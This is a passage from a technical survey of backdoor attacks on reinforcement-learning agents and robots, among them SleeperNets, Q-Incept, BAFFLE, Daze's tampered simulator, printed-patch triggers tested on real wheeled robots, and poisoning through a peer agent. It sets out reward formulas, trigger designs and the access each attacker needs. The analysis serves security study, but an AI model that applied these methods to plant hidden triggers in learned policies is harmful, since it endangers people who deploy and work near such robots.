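Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, set the altered reward according to what the robot would otherwise earn later. Let s̃ be the state s with the trigger added, and V the value of a state, meaning the discounted reward expected from there on. If the attacker puts the trigger into step t, two rewards change:

- At step t, the reward becomes 1 for the target action or 0 for any other, minus γ · V(s_{t+1}).
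- At step t − 1, the reward becomes r − γ · V(s̃_t) + γ · V(s_t), where r is the true reward.

The subtraction at step t cancels the value of future rewards, so the actions differ only in whether they earn the 1 or the 0. The correction at step t − 1 protects the normal behaviour by restoring the earlier state's value to what it was before the attack.

In the tray example, holding on leads to future rewards worth 9, so its altered reward is −9 and its total is 0. Letting go leads to no future reward, so its reward and its total are both 1.

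| Reward rule in front of the sticker | Hold on: reward now | Hold on: total | Let go: reward now | Let go: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed, c = 1 | −1 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Fixed, c = 5 | −5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| SleeperNets | −9 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the step before the sticker had a true reward of 0 and an original value of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Once the robot obeys, the triggered state is worth 1, so the corrected reward is 0 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 7.2. Adding the triggered state's discounted value, 0.9 × 1, brings the step's value back to 8.1.

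The attacker doesn't know V, so it waits until the episode ends and uses the return instead, which is the discounted sum of the rewards that actually followed. SleeperNets must therefore read and rewrite each completed episode before the learner trains on it. The attacker adds the trigger to the stored observations afterwards, so the robot never encounters it while acting, and someone watching the robot would notice nothing.

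The practical algorithm also differs from the theory. It uses +c and −c in place of 1 and 0, and multiplies the subtracted future term by a factor α. For the earlier step, it subtracts γ times the altered reward instead of γ · V(s̃_t), so it restores that step's value exactly only if nothing follows the triggered step.

### What SleeperNets guarantees

Rathbun and colleagues prove two theorems about the task that the theoretical rewards create. A policy is optimal in the triggered states if and only if it always takes the target action there, and it is optimal in the normal states if and only if it is optimal in the original task. A learner that finds the best policy therefore achieves both of the attacker's aims.

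The proof assumes that triggered states never occur naturally, that adding the trigger never makes two different states look the same, and that the attacker knows the true values under the learner's current policy. The guarantee applies only once training has succeeded, and it does not specify how many records must be altered for a neural network to learn the trojan.

The experiments compared SleeperNets with versions of TrojDRL and BadRL that do not change the agent's actions and that use the same hand-made triggers. The victim agent trained with PPO. Normal performance is given as a percentage of an unpoisoned policy's performance, capped at 100%.

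| Environment | Budget | Success: SleeperNets | Success: TrojDRL | Success: BadRL | Normal performance: SleeperNets | Normal performance: TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway Merge (driving) | 0.5% | 100% | 57.2% | 0.2% | 99.0% | 91.4% |
| Safety Car (robot navigation) | 0.5% | 100% | 86.7% | 70.6% | 96.5% | 81.3% |
| Car Racing | 0.5% | 100% | 73.0% | 44.1% | 97.0% | 26.6% |
| Bitcoin trading | 0.005% | 100% | 97.5% | 38.8% | 100% | 100% |
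| Breakout | 0.03% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 100% | 97.7% |
| Q*bert | 0.03% | 100% | 98.4% | 47.2% | 100% | 100% |

BadRL's selection of influential states backfired on Highway Merge. So few states there have a high attack value that the attack hardly altered anything.

The table shows each attack at its best setting, chosen from at least six combinations of c and α for SleeperNets and from two values of c for the other attacks. In the full results, subtracting the future return was essential only in Car Racing, where the success rate was about 23% with α = 0 and at least 97% with α = 1. In each of the other five environments, some value of c gave nearly 100% success with α = 0. Part of SleeperNets' advantage over TrojDRL must therefore come from working on finished episodes and correcting the earlier reward.

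### Keeping false rewards within the normal range

SleeperNets may need very large rewards. In the tray example, the altered reward is −9, or −99 with γ = 0.99, while true rewards lie between 0 and 1. On Highway Merge, the attacks used values of c up to 40, but the total reward for an episode is about 15. Any program that rejects or clips rewards outside the normal range would stop such an attack.

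*Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) shows that changing rewards within the range is not always enough. In the tray example, the attacker can at most report 1 for letting go and 0 for holding on, which still leaves a total of 1 for letting go and 9 for holding on. Forcing the robot to let go doesn't help, because the robot then really drops the tray and the attempt ends.

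The inception attack falsifies the record of what the robot did. The attacker finds a step at which the robot held on, adds the sticker to the stored image, changes the stored action to "let go" and sets the reward to 1. The rest of the episode is unchanged, so in the training data, letting go in front of the sticker earns 1 and is followed by future rewards worth 9. The total is 10, compared with at most 9 for holding on. Letting go has the higher return for every γ, and every reward stays within its allowed range. If the trained robot then lets go when it sees the sticker, it drops the tray.

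Rathbun and colleagues prove the same two properties for this construction as for SleeperNets, provided that the attacker can identify the best action in each state. Their practical attack, Q-Incept, estimates the best action by training its own Q-network on the victim's records. It is more likely to alter steps where the action was much better or much worse than usual. If the action was good, Q-Incept replaces it in the record with the target action and assigns the highest reward seen so far. If the action was bad and was not the target, Q-Incept adds the trigger and assigns the lowest reward, so that the victim associates ignoring the trigger with low reward.

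With all attacks restricted to the normal range of rewards, Q-Incept reached 100% success in five of seven environments and 93% in a network-defence task. SleeperNets reached 100% in Breakout, but only 56% in Q*bert and 0% in Frogger. When Rathbun and colleagues left the stored actions unchanged in the network-defence task, Q-Incept's success rate fell below 5%, so the attack depends mainly on the false actions.

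Highway Merge remained difficult. Q-Incept altered 10% of the steps there and succeeded 62% of the time, while SleeperNets succeeded only 1.5% of the time. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that the task's all-positive rewards rule out penalties, and that a crash ends the episode at once, so an agent that crashes by obeying the trigger loses all later rewards.

When a robot receives only a success label, a true reward of 1 can occur only at the end of an attempt. A range check would miss a false reward of 1 in the middle, because the value is within the range. A program that also checks when each reward occurs would catch it.

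### Changing rewards and nothing else

*Exposing Vulnerabilities in RL* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, November 2025) describes an attack that does not alter the robot's observations or actions, so the trigger must be something the robot encounters on its own during training. The attack targets Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and Walker2D, a two-legged one. The triggers are postures that a well-trained robot rarely adopts: a head angle of 3° to 4° for Hopper, and a backward lean of more than 34° for Walker2D. After training, the attacker sets the robot to the trigger angle, and the policy responds with a fixed set of joint torques that makes it fall.

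The attacker looks for the smallest reward changes that make the target policy best by a margin ε. Ma, Sun and colleagues imposed the same condition on stored datasets in 2019. Because the attacker does not know the transition probabilities or the victim's algorithm, it trains one network to estimate the Q-values it wants and another to produce the reward changes, and updates both as new records arrive.

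The main results are a fall in normal performance of 2.18% for Hopper and 4.59% for Walker2D, and a fall in triggered performance of 82.31% and 71.27%. These figures come from different margins, 0.5 for Hopper and 0.25 for Walker2D. The full set, averaged over five runs, is less even:

| Margin ε | Hopper, normal | Hopper, triggered | Walker2D, normal | Walker2D, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
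| 0.01 | −22.64% | −72.08% | −9.02% | −63.78% |
| 0.1 | −23.42% | −68.35% | −3.78% | −60.97% |
| 0.25 | −6.72% | −85.01% | −4.59% | −71.27% |
| 0.5 | −2.18% | −82.31% | −25.57% | −84.87% |
| 2 | −6.14% | −85.57% | −20.56% | −83.76% |
| 4 | −19.36% | −78.50% | −23.91% | −89.16% |

The trigger works at every margin, but the attack does not stay hidden at every margin, since a robot that has lost a quarter of its performance might not pass its owner's tests. An attacker who cannot try several margins on the same task has no obvious way to choose a good one. The trigger postures alone cause little of the damage, since unpoisoned robots lost about 1% and 5% of their performance when put into them.

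Zhang and colleagues also compared their attack with three simpler ones on CartPole, the pole-balancing task. All four planted a working trojan. On their measure of how much the rewards change in triggered states, their attack scored 1.64, while one that gives the highest possible reward to the target action and the lowest to all others scored 5.00. Their attack scores lower because it spreads its changes over many untriggered states. It may alter every reward in the buffer, so the share of records poisoned could approach 100%, although each change is small.

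### BAFFLE and stored datasets

The attack in *BAFFLE* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022) needs no access to the training process. The attacker alters a dataset and publishes it for the victim to download. As in the policy contrast attack, the attacker first trains a bad policy on the same data. The attacker then picks 10% of the records at random, adds the trigger to each, replaces the action with the bad policy's choice, and sets the reward to the 75th percentile of the dataset's rewards, a value that does not stand out. If the rest of the sequence is unchanged, the bad action also appears to lead where the original action led, much as in the inception attack.

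The tests covered Hopper, Half-Cheetah, Walker2D and a simulated driving task, and used nine offline learning algorithms. For the three robots, the trigger changed three velocity readings to their median values in the dataset. For the car, it was a white patch covering less than 1% of the image. Without the trigger, performance fell by 3.4% on average. When the trigger appeared for 20 steps in a row, performance fell by 63.2%, 53.9%, 64.7% and 47.4% in the four tasks.

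The trigger's timing matters as much as its total duration. Twenty single-step triggers, one every 50 steps, lowered the three robots' performance by only 13% to 28%, probably because a robot can often recover from one bad movement.

Gong and colleagues conclude that none of the nine algorithms was immune, but some performed so poorly without the trigger that their scores had little room to fall. One scored below zero on Half-Cheetah, and several barely learned to drive. Among the policies that drove competently, one trained with IQL lost only 9% under the 20-step trigger. Further training on clean data, for 10% of the original training time, hardly helped: triggered performance changed by between −0.9% and +8.1%.

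### What the attacker must be able to reach

All of these attackers can write to the data the robot learns from. The table lists the poisoning rates alongside the access each attack requires.

| Attack | Share of records altered | What the attacker reads | What the attacker writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | from 0.025% | each step as it happens | observations, rewards, sometimes actions |
| BadRL | 0.002% to 0.003% | each step, a simulator of the task, the policy's gradients | observations, rewards, usually actions |
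| SleeperNets | up to 0.5% | every completed episode | observations and rewards |
| Q-Incept | 0.05% to 10% | every completed episode | observations, actions and rewards |
| Hopper and Walker2D attack | potentially all | the whole buffer | rewards |
| BAFFLE | 10% | the dataset, once | observations, actions and rewards |

The rate counts only the records that the attacker changes, not how many it has to read or how long it needs access. TrojDRL alters 20,000 states, one in every 4,000, spread over the whole of training, so the attacker needs access throughout. SleeperNets can lower its rate to 0.001% in Breakout by altering records only when the attack's success rate has dropped below 100%, but the attacker must then keep measuring how the victim's policy responds to the trigger. BadRL uses a simulator to reach its low rate. BAFFLE alters the largest share of records of any attack that plants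 a visible trigger, and it is the only attack in the table that doesn't require access to the victim's computers.

A low poisoning rate makes an attack harder to notice. An inspector who examines 1,000 random records has about a 22% chance of seeing an altered one at TrojDRL's rate and about a 3% chance at a rate of 0.003%. These figures measure only how well the attack is hidden once the attacker has gained access.

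Rathbun and colleagues concede that SleeperNets requires direct control over the victim's training process, but reply that server breaches are common, citing a 2024 Verizon report that counted 5,175 of them. That figure does not measure how many intruders could rewrite a training run's records between episodes throughout the run without anyone noticing. An intruder with such access might also be able to change the training code or replace the finished policy. Poisoning is the better choice mainly if the owner guards the code and the policy more closely than the data. This is plausible, because code can be compared with a trusted copy, while a replay buffer changes all the time. Zhang, Lu and colleagues accept that access to the buffer is "not always realistic".

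Most of these attackers must also deliver the trigger after training. In the experiments, they do this by editing the simulated robot's observations or state. A sticker could replace a fixed patch of pixels, but probably not a pattern that BadRL computes for particular states. All of these results come from simulation, though researchers have separately tested hidden triggers on real wheeled robots.

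Some attackers have the necessary access without breaking in. Kiourti and colleagues considered a company that trains the policy for the owner, or one that supplies the training environment. Limits on what the attacker can alter are realistic for a supplier of environments or datasets, because the owner runs the training and can inspect what arrives. A contractor who delivers a finished network does not need to keep false rewards small or rare, because the owner never sees them.

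## Hidden triggers tested on real wheeled robots

A trigger that works in simulation may fail on a physical robot because real cameras produce noisier images, the light changes, and the attacker has to place an object in front of the robot instead of editing pixels. Two studies from 2026 trained trojaned policies in simulation and then ran them on wheeled robots. The studies differ in what they changed during training and how well they documented the physical tests.

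### A simulator that changes what actions do

*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called Daze, in which the attacker publishes a robot simulator that other people use for training. Common simulators such as MuJoCo and PyBullet only receive an action and return the next state. The robot's owner calculates the reward in separate code, so the attacker can neither see nor change it. TrojDRL, SleeperNets and Q-Incept all rewrite rewards, so none of them would work here. The attacker also doesn't know the task, because owners use the same simulator for many tasks.

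The author does control whether the simulator carries out the action that the robot chose. Daze uses this in three situations:

- **No trigger in view.** The simulator carries out the robot's action. With a small probability β, it adds the trigger to the next observation.
- **The robot answers the trigger with the target action.** The simulator ignores the command, removes the trigger and lets the robot choose again from the same position.
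- **The robot answers with any other action.** The simulator replaces the robot's actions with random ones for several steps. During these steps the robot is "dazed", and a second pattern, such as visual noise, marks its observations.

For continuous actions, such as wheel speeds, the number of random steps is a constant k times the distance between the chosen action and the target action, rounded up. The distance is the largest gap in any one component, so it can't exceed 2 if each component runs from −1 to 1. With k = 8, the robot loses control for up to 16 steps. Actions closer to the target lead to fewer random steps, which helps the learner find the target action.

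Gravity, friction and collisions stay the same throughout. The owner's rewards are also correct for the movements that the simulator carries out.

### Why the target action becomes the best one

The earlier example of the robot arm with the tray shows how this changes what the robot learns. With γ = 0.9, holding on is worth 9 and letting go is worth nothing, and the attacker wants the arm to let go when it sees a red sticker. Suppose that a random action is equally likely to be "hold on" or "let go":

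| Command in front of the sticker | What the simulator carries out | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Let go | What the robot would do without the sticker | 9 |
| Hold on | One random action, then normal control | 4.5 |
| Hold on | Three random actions, then normal control | 1.2 |

The best command is therefore "let go". The simulator never carries it out in front of the sticker, so the tray never falls there during training. A physical robot does carry it out, opening its gripper and dropping the tray.

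Daze penalizes the robot by making it move at random, so that it loses rewards it would otherwise have earned. This penalty grows with the value of the task, so Daze doesn't need a bonus large enough to exceed the robot's future rewards, as fixed-bonus attacks do. The transition attack of Rakhsha and colleagues also redirected unwanted actions, but its attacker had to know which state was worst. Random movement is bad in almost any task, so a simulator's author can use it without knowing the task.

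The proof assumes that for every policy that does no better than random choice in some state of the original task, another policy beats random choice in every state and has a higher value than the first in every state. Random choice is then never part of the best behaviour. The assumption fails if, for example, all the actions in some state are equally good. Rathbun and colleagues argue that the attack should still work in such a task, as long as the dazed robot may later reach a state where random movement does harm.

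Under this assumption, they prove two theorems about the tampered task. Every optimal policy takes the target action whenever the trigger is present. Every optimal policy is also optimal in the original task whenever the trigger is absent. (With continuous actions, an action close enough to the target counts as the target action.)

Like the theorems for SleeperNets, these apply to a learner that has finished learning, and they give no bound on how long that takes. An untrained robot already moves almost at random, so being dazed reduces its reward only slightly at first, and the incentive to obey grows as the robot improves. The theorems also assume that obeying takes no time, but in the experiments it uses up one step, which lowers the 9 in the table to about 8.1.

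### Results in simulation

The main tests used PPO with β = 1%. An attack succeeded if every component of the robot's action came within 0.2 of the target. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Task | Success: Daze | Success: TrojDRL | Success: SleeperNets | Normal return: Daze | Normal return: no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 92.4% | 20.3% | 3.3% | 1,628 | 1,736 |
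| Hopper | 94.1% | 25.6% | 7.5% | 2,322 | 2,085 |
| Reacher (robot arm) | 98.5% | 65.5% | 0.0% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Intersection | 92.3% | 65.5% | 99.8% | 227 | 238 |
| Waiter | 93.2% | 5.4% | 74.5% | 393 | 441 |

The original table lists Intersection and Waiter under "Real World Environments", because physical versions of both exist. The success rates nevertheless come from simulation.

Daze did better than the other two attacks in four of the five tasks, even though those attacks could read and change the rewards. In Intersection, SleeperNets triggered the target action more often than Daze, but the robot's average normal return fell to 159, and the result varied widely between training runs. The comparison probably favors Daze, because TrojDRL and SleeperNets were designed for a short list of separate actions, and Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt them to continuous ones. In four Atari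 games, where the attacks needed no adaptation, SleeperNets succeeded 100% of the time and Daze between 97.6% and 99.9%.

Tests on Hopper support the explanation that random movement makes the attack succeed. The attack succeeded only 25% to 40% of the time with k = 1, where a disobedient robot loses control for at most two steps, but 86% to 98% of the time with k = 16. Showing the trigger more often did not raise the success rate. At k = 8, the attack succeeded 94% of the time with β = 0.5% and 86% with β = 2%.

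Daze's success rate also varied with the learning algorithm. Against TD3, it was at least 99.5% in all three standard robot tasks. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that TD3 learns faster that dazed states are bad because it trains on the estimated value of the next state, while PPO uses noisier totals of the rewards that followed. Against DQN in the game Breakout, the success rate was 74% at β = 0.3% and 90% at β = 1%.

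β understates how much the simulator interferes because it counts only the steps that show the trigger. Dazed steps added another 0.3% in Hopper and 2.3% in Intersection, so Daze altered about 3.3% of all steps in Intersection.

Checking the rewards would not reveal the attack, since every reward is genuine. The altered observations and actions might also go unnoticed, because engineers often add random noise to images and movements during training so that the policy copes with an imperfect real robot (domain randomisation). An attacker could hide Daze among these disturbances. Rathbun and colleagues recommend simulators whose code the owner can inspect. In the version they tested, the robot's position stays exactly the same for one step after the target action, whatever movement it commanded, and an owner could look for this.

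### The intersection test

For the physical version of Intersection, Rathbun and colleagues used two TurtleBot2s, which are small wheeled research robots. One follows a fixed program that stops it before a crossing for a random time, then sends it straight across or turns it right. The other runs the learned policy and should wait until the way is clear. During training, it earned rewards for progress, plus 200 for reaching the far side, and lost 100 for a collision.

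The policy receives the last eight images from a depth camera, which measures distances instead of colours. The trigger is a small plus-shaped object, and the target action is full speed ahead on both wheels. In simulation, the researchers varied the object's position, size and depth values so that the policy would recognise it under different conditions. For the physical test, they cut the shape out of foam and hung it from the ceiling. They made the simulated and real spaces nearly the same size and surrounded both with flat walls, which removed background objects that might have confused the policy.

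Without the foam shape, the robot waited and then crossed. In one filmed run with the shape present, it began to stop, then drove on and hit the other robot. In the second task, called Waiter, a larger Fetch robot had to carry a ball on a plate to a table three metres away. When the trigger appeared, the robot turned sharply left, crashed into a wall and dropped the ball.

The physical evidence consists of these videos and, for each task, plots of the robot's speeds from two runs. Rathbun and colleagues do not report the number of trials or the success rate on hardware. The runs show that the trigger can work on a real robot, but we cannot tell from the 92.3% in simulation how often it would.

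They also describe no physical run in which an unpoisoned policy faced the foam shape. Kiourti and colleagues required this comparison because a strange object might disturb any policy. But such a disturbance is unlikely to explain the robots' movements. One robot drove almost perfectly straight and the other kept turning left, and a confused policy would probably not have matched both target actions.

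### A printed patch on the floor

*Diffusion-Guided Backdoor Attacks in Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates from a physical robot. The team at Hong Kong Polytechnic University used a TurtleBot3, which has a top speed of 0.22 metres per second and has to drive to a goal while avoiding obstacles. The policy receives a colour image and 36 distances measured by lidar, a laser sensor. The trigger is a printed patch on the floor, which changes the camera image but not the lidar readings.

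The attacker picks what the robot should do when the patch is in view: stop, drive straight ahead, turn left or turn right. Training starts from a policy that already navigates well. In each round, the attacker takes 2,048 recorded steps and selects the 102 (5%) with the largest advantages, positive or negative, because these affect PPO's updates most. The attacker then pastes the patch into the image from each selected step, covering about 4% of the image.

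A diffusion model, a network that produces images by gradually removing noise, generates a new patch to suit each camera image. The attacker then varies the patch's brightness, contrast and scale, and sometimes covers part of it, to imitate wear, shadows and distance. For the physical test, the researchers print a single patch made by the same model.

On the real robot, this method triggered the chosen behaviour in 83.5% of trials. BadRL managed 57.0%, TrojDRL 34.5% and SleeperNets 21.3%. Without the patch, the robot completed its normal task in 89.1% of trials. Huang and colleagues also measured what happened when they removed one part of the method or altered more steps:

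| Version | Chosen behaviour triggered | Normal task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Full method, 5% of steps | 83.5% | 89.1% |
| One fixed patch | 43.4% | 86.0% |
| No variation in brightness, scale and so on | 56.7% | 88.5% |
| Steps chosen at random | 51.6% | 90.2% |
| Full method, 10% of steps | 88.7% | 87.3% |
| Full method, 15% of steps | 89.4% | 81.6% |

Going from 10% to 15% of steps gained less than one percentage point of attack success and cost almost six points of normal performance.

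The second learning algorithm was TRPO, a predecessor of PPO that strictly limits how much each update can change the policy. Attack success rates were generally lower than with PPO, but the diffusion method again had the highest, and normal performance stayed high under every attack.

### Why the other attacks did worse

In Atari games, the policy's only input is the screen image, part of which the attacker can edit. To choose a movement, the TurtleBot3's network combines image features with lidar distances, which change as the robot moves and which the attacker can't alter. A policy that learned to react to a patch in one set of surroundings may therefore ignore the same patch elsewhere, which is how Huang and colleagues explain why a fixed patch fails so often.

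Another version of their paper gives a different explanation. Software between the policy and the motors limits the robot's speed, smooths its movements and prevents collisions, so it may weaken or block the commands the trigger produces. Both causes could contribute. To separate them, the researchers would have to repeat the test without the safety software, or with a policy that doesn't use the lidar, but they report neither comparison.

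SleeperNets was the least effective of the three attacks on real robots, although it had beaten TrojDRL in simulation. Its calculated rewards do not help the network recognise a printed patch from a new angle or in different light. BadRL did best, possibly because it tailors its trigger pattern to the victim's network.

During training, the attacker tunes the generator so that its patches push the policy towards the chosen behaviour. The ablation replaces the generator with one fixed patch, which removes both the tuning and the variety, so it doesn't show exactly why the generator helps. Testing a set of varied but untuned patches would show which matters more.

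### How much of the training each attacker controls

Huang and colleagues state that their attacker can only add patches to a small share of the training data. Their algorithm does more than this. In each round, it first makes an ordinary PPO update from the unaltered records. It then makes a second update to the policy, using the images with patches, to reduce

(v − v†)² / v_max² + (w − w†)² / w_max²

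Here v and w are the forward and turning speeds the policy commands, v† and w† are the speeds the attacker wants, and v_max and w_max are the robot's limits. A third step adjusts the patch generator to reduce the same quantity.

The second update does not use rewards. It directly trains the policy to command specific speeds when the patch is in view, much as training on human demonstrations would. Adding this update requires control of the training program, so an attacker who could only edit stored images could not do it. The method therefore suits a contractor who trains the policy and delivers the finished network, and the 5% figure is not comparable with the rates for attacks that only alter data.

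No ablation removes the added objective, so its contribution is unknown. The version with one fixed patch kept the objective but scored 43.4%, below BadRL's 57.0%, so the objective does not explain the whole lead over the other attacks.

Daze's attacker has much less access to the owner's computers than the patch study's attacker does. It needs no access to the rewards, the policy network or the learning algorithm, but it controls everything the simulator returns, and the attack works only if the owner chooses that simulator. Daze is therefore better evidence that an outside supplier could plant a trojan, while the patch study has better measurements of a trigger on a real robot.

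Both studies trained their policies in simulation, Daze in PyBullet and the patch study in Gazebo. Neither shows an attacker poisoning a robot that learns from its own physical attempts. Daze's attack would be hard to repeat on such a robot, because the attacker would have to replace the commands sent to its motors, and someone who can do that already controls the robot.

Huang and colleagues do not say how many physical trials lie behind their percentages, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error. With few trials, that margin can be wide, as the results in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) show. The researchers trained two commercial robot arms from human demonstrations, without reinforcement learning. They altered five of the demonstrations, or 10%, so that an arm would drop what it was lifting when an ordinary workshop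 object appeared in the camera's view. The attack worked in 36 of 40 runs overall, and in 8 to 10 of the 10 runs for each combination of arm and task. By a standard calculation, 9 successes in 10 runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%.

### False shapes and false predictions

Two other studies from 2026 poison transitions without tampering with the simulator program. The first, *Your Robot Was Trained on a Lie* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), alters the objects that developers load into the simulator. A simulated object has a visual mesh, which determines how it looks, and a collision mesh, which the physics engine uses to work out contacts. The two normally differ a little, because the collision mesh is simplified to make it faster to compute. The attack changes only the collision mesh, so the robot learns grasps that hold the false shape but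 slip off the real one. The policy does well when its owner tests it in the simulator. The attack has no trigger, so the policy fails whenever the robot tries to grasp the real object.

Xu and colleagues tested the attack in 360 trials with a physical Franka arm, using three objects, 20 starting positions for each and three attempts per position. Judged by the majority result at each position, policies trained on correct shapes succeeded at 93% of positions and policies trained on false shapes at 32%. Success fell from 100% to 10% for a sugar box, but only from 95% to 70% for a mug. The researchers used 3D-printed copies and gave the robot each object's exact position, which kept other errors out of the comparison but made the task easier than ordinary use. The attack works through contact, so they don't expect it to affect robots that only navigate.

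The second study targets world models, networks that predict what a robot will observe after an action. Developers can train a policy inside such a model instead of a hand-built simulator. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (Rathbun, Agha and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who supplies video recordings of robots. The attacker slightly changes the colours of some frames that contain a trigger object. When training starts from one of these frames, the model's predictions become useless unless the policy chooses the attacker's target action. The attack resembles Daze, but uses nonsensical predictions instead of random movement.

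Rathbun and colleagues trained policies for a simulated reaching task in a model called r2Dreamer, with 25% of the starting images altered. When the trigger appeared, these policies chose actions an average of 0.51 from the target, compared with 1.41 for unpoisoned policies. The poisoned policies' normal return was unchanged. In another model, Dino WM, altering 5% of the starting states was enough to plant a trojan in a simple navigation task. The attacker needs full access to the world model's network to calculate the changes, which is realistic if the developer uses a public model. The researchers evaluated the resulting policies in ordinary simulators, not on a physical robot.

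## Poisoning a learner by acting in its environment

Someone without access to a robot's data, simulator or training computer may still affect what it learns by how they act near it. If a customer blocks an aisle whenever a robot enters, the robot records real failures and may learn to avoid that aisle. As with Daze, a check for false rewards would find nothing. Most research on such attacks uses simulations in which two programs, called agents, act in the same environment and the attacker controls one of them.

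### One agent's behaviour is part of another's task

In *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues (2023) study a learner that shares its environment with a peer. The attacker replaces the peer's default policy with another fixed policy, and the learner then finds its best response to the new policy.

The learner's reward and next state depend on the peer's action a₁ as well as its own action a₂. If the peer chooses a₁ with probability π₁(a₁ | s), the learner in effect faces an ordinary MDP with

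- R(s, a₂) = Σ π₁(a₁ | s) · R(s, a₁, a₂)
- P(s′ | s, a₂) = Σ π₁(a₁ | s) · P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂)

where both sums run over the peer's actions. A change in the peer's policy can therefore alter rewards and transitions together. However, the attacker can only mix rewards and transitions that the peer's actions already make possible, so some target policies are out of reach.

An example adapted from the paper, set in an invented workshop, shows this. A robot brings tools to a worker who stands at a left or right bench, and it must choose where to go before it sees where the worker is. It gets a reward of 1 at the correct bench, 0 at the wrong one and r if it waits in the middle. The worker normally stands on the left, so the robot learns to go left. The attacker, who controls the worker, wants the robot to wait.

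If the worker spends a share q of the time on the left, going left earns q on average and going right earns 1 − q, so at least one of them earns 0.5 or more. Waiting can therefore be best by a margin ε only if its reward r is at least 0.5 + ε and the worker switches benches unpredictably. If waiting earns 0.4, nothing the worker does will teach the robot to wait. An attacker who could edit the rewards could make waiting best by raising r above 1.

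Mohammadi and colleagues prove that deciding whether a target policy is reachable is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every large task. The peer's policy affects both the rewards and how often the learner visits each state, and these two effects multiply. The hardness result does not protect any particular robot, because an attacker can search for a policy that works without knowing whether one exists.

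### What the attack costs

The cost of an attack is the peer's departure from its default behaviour. In each state, it is the sum of the absolute changes in the peer's action probabilities, and a norm with parameter p combines the states. Any successful attack costs at least

½(1 − γ) · (largest χ) ÷ (largest reward + γ · largest value)

Here χ measures how much the learner gains by departing from the target policy in one state while the peer follows its default policy. The bounds of Rakhsha and colleagues use a similar quantity.

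The upper bound covers only tasks in which the peer affects rewards but not transitions, and in which the learner keeps returning to every state. The attacker first looks for the peer policy that gives the target policy its largest guaranteed lead. If this lead is at least ε, the attack is possible and costs at most

2 · |S|^(1/p) · the largest value of χ_ε ÷ (χ* + χ_ε)

where |S| is the number of states, χ_ε is χ with the margin ε included, and χ* is the part of the lead beyond ε, scaled in the same way as χ.

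In the workshop, suppose r = 0.6, ε = 0.05 and each episode has one step, so γ = 0. The lower bound is ½ × 0.4 = 0.2. If the worker splits the time evenly, waiting leads by 0.1, so the upper bound is 2 × 0.45 ÷ (0.05 + 0.45) = 1.8. The smallest successful attack keeps the worker on the left 55% of the time and has size 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.9. The bounds rule out little here, since no attack in a one-state task can have a size above 2.

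Two of the simulations resemble things that people do around robots. In one, the learner stocks a warehouse and the attacker controls customer demand, which is normally random between 0 and 9 items. The attacker wants the learner to always refill the stock to seven items. A search that changed the demand in small steps found attacks that took less effort than ordering seven items every time. When the attacker had less influence over the peer, the target policy was harder to enforce.

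The other simulation, 1D Push, has two agents on a line. The learner gets more reward the closer it gets to a goal, and it cannot pass through the other agent. The attacker can therefore teach it to stop short of the goal by blocking its path. In a two-dimensional version, the learner could go around the attacker's agent, so the researchers added a penalty for coming close to it. The attacker learned its behaviour by practising against a simulated copy of the learner.

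### An opponent that loses on purpose

*Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that plants a trojan in a learner through another agent it practises with. Developers often download such agents ready-made, and here the attacker publishes one. The agent makes only legal moves and cannot read or change the victim's observations, rewards or network. The trigger is a short series of moves by this agent, by default standing still for four steps. The attacker wants the victim to respond with a harmful series of its own, such as also standing still for four steps.

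During the victim's training, the downloaded agent switches between four modes:

1. **Winning.** It plays normally. At each step, it starts the trigger with a small probability.
2. **Triggering.** It stands still for four steps.
3. **Observing.** A separate network works out the victim's moves from changes on the screen, with an accuracy above 99.5%. If the victim gives any other response, the agent goes back to playing normally.
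4. **Rewarding.** If the victim gives the wanted response, the agent starts to lose deliberately. It avoids the ball in Pong, moves its head into the opponent's fist in Boxing and hits the nearest wall in Surround. Once it has lost a set amount, it plays normally again.

The victim's points are genuine, and ordinary learning credits the four idle moves that preceded them. This attacker makes the wanted response valuable by conceding points, whereas SleeperNets rewrote stored rewards.

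Liu and colleagues tested the attack on the three games with two learning algorithms and two kinds of network, a CNN and an LSTM. The CNN receives only the last ten frames, while the LSTM also retains information from earlier ones. The table gives the results for PPO with a trigger probability of 3% during training. The last two columns show the victim's return when an opponent after training uses 10% or 30% of its steps for the trigger.

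| Game and network | Trigger success | Return, no trigger | Return, 10% | Return, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, CNN | 34.4% | 15.3 | 12.5 | 9.4 |
| Pong, LSTM | 48.0% | 14.1 | 7.5 | 3.7 |
| Boxing, CNN | 35.0% | 87.6 | 69.4 | 57.1 |
| Boxing, LSTM | 91.3% | 82.6 | 67.9 | 13.1 |
| Surround, CNN | 67.3% | 8.9 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Surround, LSTM | 83.2% | 9.0 | 4.5 | 0.7 |

The paper's summary reports a peak success rate above 90% and an 80% fall in returns with 3% of the data corrupted. The peak success rate was in Boxing, with an LSTM. The return there fell by 84% when the opponent spent 30% of its steps on the trigger, but only 18% when it spent 10%. Networks with a memory were more vulnerable in every game, probably because the benefit of obeying comes some time after the trigger.

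The 3% is the probability that the agent starts a trigger at any given step of normal play, not a measured share of altered data. At that rate, the agent plays normally for about 33 steps and then stands still for four. By a rough count, idling and deliberate losing together take up at least a tenth of the steps.

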